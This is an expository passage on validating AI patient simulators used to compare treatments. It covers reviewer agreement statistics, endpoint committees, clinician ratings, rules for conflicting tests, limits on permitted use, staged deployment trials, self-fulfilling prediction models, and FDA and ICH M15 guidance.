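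Reviewers who see the simulator's advice may simply follow it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with help from a language model, without being told that its answers or citations were wrong for some questions. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. A tester can measure this influence by comparing reviewers who see the advice with reviewers who do not. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) made that comparison among critical care physicians, and counted choices close to the advice as well as exact matches.

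Heart failure trials offer one way to settle disagreements between reviewers. In the procedure described in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024), two experts review each event independently. If they disagree, a committee discusses the case, and its chair breaks any tie. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) found little consensus on which procedure is best.

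### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose two reviewers rate 100 simulated courses:

| | Reviewer B: plausible | Reviewer B: implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: plausible | 70 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: implausible | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But each calls 80% of the courses plausible, so they would often agree even if they rated at random. Both would say "plausible" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "implausible" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a total of 68%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds this:

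kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for kappa here is roughly 0.13 to 0.62. Although the reviewers in the table agree on 80% of cases overall, reviewer B agrees only half the time when reviewer A calls a course implausible.

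Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had agreed on 40 plausible and 40 implausible courses, with the same 20 disagreements, kappa would be 0.6. The tester should therefore publish the full table along with kappa. Even perfect agreement would not show that the reviewers are right, since both may share a mistaken belief.

### How much endpoint committees change trial results

Many trials have an *endpoint committee*, a group of experts who check the outcomes that local investigators report. Wandel and colleagues examined seven trials with 46,691 patients, in which the committees did not know which treatment each patient had received. The committees confirmed 88 to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62 to 88% of reported hospitalizations for heart failure.

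The estimated treatment effects generally changed little. In PARAGON-HF, however, the result was borderline with the committee's decisions but nominally positive with the investigators' reports. Nearly 92% of the events that this trial's committee rejected lacked adequate documentation, so some were probably real. In PARADIGM-HF, another of the trials, later mortality was almost the same after confirmed hospitalizations (36.7%) as after rejected ones (36.4%).

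Committees also made little difference in other blinded trials. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* found that adjudication did not substantially change the results of a stroke trial with 4,881 patients. In a trial of a stomach cancer drug, *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that the central and local assessments disagreed about 8 of 147 patients and that the two hazard ratios were 0.39 and 0.40.

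Blinding helps because it tends to make mistakes equally common in both groups. In the bleeding example, missing a fifth of bleeds in each group changes the rates from 5% and 2% to 4% and 1.6%, so the drug appears to cause 2.4 bleeds per 100 patients instead of 3. In ordinary records, clinicians know who took the drug and may watch those patients more closely. If they record every bleed in treated patients but only half of those in untreated patients, the drug appears to cause 4 bleeds per 100. Blinded chart review can correct how clinicians classified a bleed, but it can't find bleeds they never recorded. Expert review is therefore more useful for a matched cohort than for a blinded trial, and it isn't needed for deaths from any cause.

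### Clinicians' ratings of simulated patients and treatment plans

In *Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), 15 critical care physicians each reviewed 30 simulated intensive-care courses. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings averaged 3.9 for realism and 3.7 for physiological coherence. These ratings did not test treatment effects. To do that, Chang and colleagues simulated early or delayed fluids and compared the results with matched real patients, but hidden confounding in the cohort can bias this comparison.

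In *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians rated simulated clinical courses for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Their average ratings on five questions ranged from 3.68 to 4.20 out of 5. Pairs of clinicians gave the same score 38 to 53% of the time and scores within one point of each other 87 to 93% of the time.

Clinicians gave identical scores 51.7% of the time and were within one point 91.7% of the time, but chance could produce most of this agreement. The ratings for clinical plausibility averaged 4.10, with a standard deviation of 0.59. A mix of 13% 3s, 64% 4s and 23% 5s would have the same average and spread. Two clinicians choosing at random from that mix would give identical scores 48% of the time and be within one point 94% of the time.

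The clinicians in both studies rated only simulated courses, so their ratings cannot be compared with ratings of real patients. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (Ballyk, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison from a blinded review of 25 real and simulated kidney patients. Half of the simulated patients drew no objection from any reviewer, compared with only 14% of the real ones.

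The model that reviewers preferred added noise to protect privacy, which made its output statistically less like the real data than another version's. Yet its simulated patients averaged 4.35 on one measure of realism, compared with 3.29 for real patients. A classifier trained on these simulated patients to identify diabetes had an AUROC of 0.549 in real patients, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.730 for one trained on real data.

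Real patients may look less realistic because their records are irregular and incomplete. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), physicians judged 75.0% of real records and 60.7% of simulated ones to be written by a human, and rated the simulated records more complete. A developer who selects for high ratings may therefore get a simulator that produces only typical patients. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients tend to answer like an average patient, even when each transcript is plausible. A treatment simulator with the same fault could miss patients who respond unusually well or badly.

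Studies of treatment plans differ in how well they blind reviewers. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists rated 237 plans for 79 patients without knowing whether an oncologist or one of two language models had written them. The reviewers in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026) knew they were assessing an AI tool, since one question was whether they would recommend it to colleagues. Their average scores for the absence of safety concerns ranged from 4.40 to 4.80 out of 5. Even blinded ratings measure whether a plan agrees with accepted practice rather than what would happen to the patient.

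### When there is too little data for other tests

Expert review is arguably the only practical check on a simulator for a rare condition or treatment. Yang and colleagues had records of 874 ECMO patients from two medical centres, and 36% of them died. Even if half of these patients had been randomly assigned to each of two treatments, the difference in death rates would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Waiting for enough patients to measure an effect to within 2 points could take decades.

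It makes sense to ask clinicians to look for errors, because they can recognize an impossible blood pressure or a drug given to someone who cannot take it without needing a large data set. Their judgment is much less useful for deciding whether to accept the simulator's treatment effects. Clinicians who have treated few patients like those being simulated have little experience to judge from. That experience may also contain the same confounding as the records, because clinicians chose treatments according to how sick patients were. Yang and colleagues warn that plausibility "does not imply causal validity". Experts had reviewed the Pulse engine, for example, before patient data showed that some of its predictions were wrong.

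## Deciding what the results allow the simulator to be used for

These tests usually produce a mixture of passes, failures and inconclusive results. The table lists the errors each test can catch and its result for the faulty simulator, which lacks severity data and wrongly predicts that the drug raises the death rate.

| Test | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | Result for the faulty simulator |
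|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of past outcomes | Wrong risks under usual care | Wrong treatment effects | Pass |
| Held-out hospitals | Errors tied to local patients, coding or prescribing | Confounding that is the same at every hospital | Pass where prescribing is the same; fail where it ignores severity |
| Matched or reweighted cohort | Confounding by recorded factors | Confounding by unrecorded factors | Pass if the cohort lacks severity; fail if it includes it |
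| Negative control outcome | Confounding that also affects an outcome the drug can't change | Confounding of the main outcome alone | Fail |
| Worst-case bounds | Predictions that no amount of confounding could explain | Most moderate errors, and any error in an effect's direction | Pass |
| Natural experiment | Wrong effects in patients whose treatment changed | Wrong effects in other patients | Fail in the drug shortage |
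| Randomized trial | Wrong average effects in the trial's patients | Errors in other patients, and in rare harms | Fail, even with 50 patients per arm |
| Clinicians' review | Impossible courses and unsuitable treatments | Wrong effects in plausible patients | Pass |

### Why passes are not votes

Suppose none of the hospitals recorded severity, and the developer counts each of 20 hospitals with identical prescribing as a separate test. The faulty simulator then passes 24 of 27 tests (89%) but has the direction of the drug's effect wrong.

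Of the 24 passes, 21 come from the hospitals and the matched cohort. All 21 depend on records that don't include severity, so together they provide little more evidence than one pass would.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence that a simulator is correct if the tests don't all miss the same errors. Suppose half of all simulators are wrong, correct ones always pass, and each of five tests catches half of the wrong ones. If the tests catch errors independently, 1 in 32 wrong simulators passes all five, so a simulator that passes has a 97% chance of being correct. If all five tests miss the same errors, half of the wrong simulators pass, and the chance is 67%, the same as after one test.

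Agreement between two methods can mislead in the same way. At a webinar hosted by the MRCT Center (2026), a research centre for clinical trials, Chao-Yi Wu of Massachusetts General Hospital described two substitutes for a control group in a trial of regular video conversations for 186 socially isolated people aged 75 or over. One used matched patients from historical data, and the other used simulated patients. The two methods mostly identified the same people as having responded to treatment, with agreement of 0.92 on one cognitive test and 0.87 on another. But both started from historical data, so they could share errors.

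For each pass, a developer should therefore ask which error would have caused a failure, and whether another test had already checked for it.

### When results conflict

The developer should register rules for resolving conflicts along with the rest of the plan, because it is easy to find a reason to dismiss a failure afterwards. These rules cover the most common cases:

1. Check that both tests concern the same patients, treatments and outcome. The drug in the example prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients overall, 8.4 per 100 among those who took it and 10 per 100 among those who lost it in the shortage. A correct simulator should give all three answers.
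2. Treat an inconclusive result as missing evidence. It neither supports the simulator nor counts against it.
3. If a prediction falls outside the worst-case bounds, check the sample and the coding of the treatment. If both are sound, reject the prediction whatever the other tests show.
4. If a sound randomized trial and a cohort disagree about the same comparison, as they did for PARADIGM-HF, use the trial.
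5. If a natural experiment and a cohort disagree and no trial exists, look for a broken assumption in each. Until someone finds the cause, use the simulator only to suggest research.
6. If the developer changes the simulator after a failure, test the new version on data that played no part in the change.

A failed test rules out only the uses that depend on the prediction that failed. A simulator that predicts bleeding incorrectly may still predict deaths correctly, but it cannot be used to decide on a treatment whose value depends on both.

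### Limiting use to what the tests covered

The developer should turn the results into a written statement of permitted use. For the vasopressor protocol, it might read: "This version may be used to compare the effects of early and delayed vasopressors on deaths within 90 days among adults in emergency departments who meet the listed criteria." The software should enforce the statement by giving no estimate for anyone else.

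A simulator that has only been shown to predict the average effect should not be used to make claims about subgroups. The simulator that ignores severity gets the average effect right, so a health service could use it to compare treating everyone with treating nobody, but not to decide who should get a scarce drug.

The limits on the simulator's use should also cover the timing of outcomes. Wu noted that a trial may measure its outcome at two months when the historical data come from visits a year apart. A simulator trained on yearly visits can predict the outcome at two months, but those data can't be used to check the prediction.

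### How much evidence each use needs

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) offers a practical way to match the evidence for a model to its intended use. It defines a model's risk by how much the model contributes to a decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be.

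In one of its examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and only a model is used to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the seriousness of a wrong decision are both rated high, so the risk is high. In another, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium.

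The same reasoning gives four grades of use for a patient simulator:

| Use | What happens if the simulator is wrong | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting research hypotheses | Researchers waste time on a poor idea | Accurate forecasts on outside data, and correct directions for well-understood drugs |
| Designing a trial | The trial is too small or studies the wrong patients | Agreement with earlier trials of similar treatments |
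| Advising clinicians | Some patients get the worse treatment | Agreement with randomized evidence for the same comparison, then a randomized trial of the advice |
| Acting automatically | Patients get the worse treatment before anyone can object | All of the above, a randomized trial of the automatic system, dose limits and a tested way to stop it |

Uses within a single trial can also differ in risk. At the MRCT Center's webinar, Daniele Bertolini of Unlearn.AI, which makes digital twins for trials, rated the statistical risk as minimal when analysts use predictions only to adjust the analysis of a trial that has real controls, but rated the consequences of a wrong decision as high when predictions replace the controls. Replacing controls therefore needs much stronger evidence than the table's minimum for trial design.

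Requiring a clinician's approval reduces the simulator's influence only if clinicians notice its mistakes. The FDA's draft therefore recommends testing the person and the model together when a person makes the final decision.

The FDA lists five options for a developer whose evidence is too weak for the intended use: relying more on other evidence, testing more rigorously or adding training data, adding safeguards, changing the modelling approach, and narrowing or abandoning the use.

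Most current systems are probably limited to the first two grades. Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the research they reviewed used past patient data, covered a single task or had not reached patients.

### From silent running to a randomized comparison

Before a simulator advises clinicians, its developer should test it on new patients in three steps.

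The first is *silent running*. The simulator receives live records and stores its predictions in a locked file that nobody treating the patients sees. This reveals practical problems, such as laboratory results that arrive too late or codes the model does not recognize, and shows how often the simulator's advice would differ from the clinician's choice. Silent running tests only factual predictions because care does not change, so the faulty simulator would pass.

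The second step is a small supervised pilot, in which clinicians see the simulator's advice but must approve every treatment. Investigators decide beforehand what would stop the pilot. They then record how often clinicians follow the advice, why they reject it and whether using the simulator slows care. The pilot is too small to show that the advice is safe. Among 100 patients like those in the example, following the faulty simulator's advice to treat nobody would raise expected deaths from about 26 to 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

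The third step is a randomized trial that compares patients' outcomes under care with and without the simulator. It is usually better to randomize clinicians or hospitals than patients, because a clinician who sees advice about one patient may apply it to the next.

Such trials need to be large because the advice changes treatment for only some patients. In the example, usual care gives the drug to half the patients, and 25.8% of all patients die. A correct simulator would advise treating everyone, which would lower the death rate to 24%. A trial would need about 9,100 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If clinicians followed only half of the new advice, it would need about 37,000 per group.

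Randomizing hospitals instead of individual patients increases the number of patients a trial needs, because patients at one hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and ICC, the intraclass correlation coefficient, measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per hospital and an ICC of 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

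### A randomized trial in Kenya

Few systems have reached the third step. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), a systematic review of randomized trials, describes the clinical impact of these systems as uncertain because most studies focus on developing models.

A recent exception is AI Consult, a language model built into the electronic records of Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of primary care clinics. According to ReachMD, a medical news site, investigators compared the record system with and without the AI in a cluster-randomized trial at 16 clinics. The trial included more than 9,600 patients, and clinicians kept full responsibility for care. AI Consult supports clinicians' decisions and does not simulate patients, but the same trial design would suit a patient simulator.

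The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% of visits without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, and ReachMD also reports lower antibiotic-related costs. If the investigators had measured only the quality of decisions, the tool would have looked like a clear success.

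University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. The trial rules out a large increase in treatment failure, but not a modest one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, and accounting for clustering would probably widen it. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group even without clustering.

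### When a harmful model appears to be right

Once clinicians use a model, it changes the treatments and outcomes in later records, which can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this for models that predict outcomes under existing care.

Their example concerns radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. A hospital wants to avoid treating people who will not benefit, so it reserves radiotherapy for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps most. The table adds invented numbers, with 100 patients in each group:

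| | Slow-growing tumour: alive at 6 months | Fast-growing tumour: alive at 6 months | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, but the model now ranks patients more accurately because the patients it predicted would die sooner no longer get treatment.

A helpful model can appear to get worse. Suppose nobody in the 2,000-patient example has been receiving the drug, and clinicians start giving the drug to all severe patients because of a model that predicts risk from severity. Deaths fall from 600 to 500, but the AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.70 because the severe patients' risk is now closer to that of the other patients. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

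Calibration does not solve the problem, because van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it, its use has changed no outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients in whom it has no effect. Poor calibration after release can therefore result from either harm or benefit. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 30% do. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will predict 30% and be perfectly calibrated again, and withholding treatment will seem even more reasonable.

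These proofs cover a simple case where the hospital previously treated everyone or nobody and the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that developers who want to improve treatment decisions should instead predict outcomes under each treatment, as a what-if simulator does.

Following a faulty what-if simulator can also produce records that seem to confirm its mistakes. Suppose clinicians follow the faulty simulator and withhold the drug from everyone except 100 severe patients, who get it as a last resort. If these patients have the same risks as other severe patients, 40 of the 100 die, compared with 550 of the 1,900 untreated patients (28.9%). The drug still appears harmful, so retraining the simulator on these records would lead to the same advice. Meanwhile, total deaths have risen from 516 to 590.

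To detect this, a hospital needs to monitor treatment rates and patients' outcomes as well as accuracy. It should also record what the simulator advised, whether the clinician saw the advice and what treatment the patient received. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons can mix the model's effect with the effects of other changes, and they consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test. Withholding the simulator from some randomly chosen clinicians after release would preserve a fair comparison.

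### When to test again

A developer should retest the simulator when any of these things happens:

- The developer changes any part of the registered version.
- A hospital changes its laboratory equipment, record system or coding.
- A new hospital or a new kind of patient starts using the simulator.
- A guideline, a shortage, a new drug or the simulator itself changes how clinicians prescribe.
- A new trial reports on a comparison the simulator makes.
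- A fixed period passes, such as a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. A new laboratory machine may require only another period of silent running, while a retrained model needs to go through every test that supports its permitted use again. Until the new results are available, the hospital can move the simulator to a lower grade, for example by requiring a clinician's approval instead of allowing automatic treatment.

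Numerical triggers need to allow for chance. With 200 patients a month and a true death rate of 26%, the observed rate will differ from the true one by more than 2 percentage points in about half of months. A hospital could pool several months or set a wider limit for any single month.

### What regulators ask for

Current rules draw heavily on ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for physics-based models of medical devices. It defines credibility as trust in a model's predictions for one particular use, based on evidence the developer collects. The FDA recognizes the standard for devices and has adapted its main ideas for AI in drug development.

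The FDA's 2025 framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish its credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that role.

The framework is a draft, not a legal requirement. FDA lists it as "not for implementation", and the agency's drug centre still described it as a draft in June 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The framework applies to AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover whether a model is a medical device, and a simulator that advises clinicians may be one.

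A second framework, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), known as M15, is final. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted it on 29 January 2026. The European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines had approved it six days earlier, according to EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). It took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to IntuitionLabs. The American version, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), followed in June and is not binding.

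M15 covers machine learning as well as older kinds of model, and rates risk much as the FDA's draft does. It also calls for assessing how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally expect. It recommends writing the analysis plan in advance, and says that validation on independent data can be essential for some uses. Like the FDA's draft, it concerns drug development. In Europe, software that advises clinicians can fall under separate laws on medical devices and AI.

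Neither framework specifically requires a test of interventional validity. In its draft, the FDA suggests measures such as AUROC and sensitivity, and asks how well predictions agree with observed data. The faulty simulator could do well on calibration, so a developer who makes claims about treatment effects should add tests of those effects to the plan. The FDA encourages developers to discuss the model's risk and the plan with the agency before testing begins.

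The rules for AI used in patient care are still developing. The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency might finalize it in fiscal 2026 if resources allowed. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Several senior officials have also left, which has made the pace of new policy uncertain (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).
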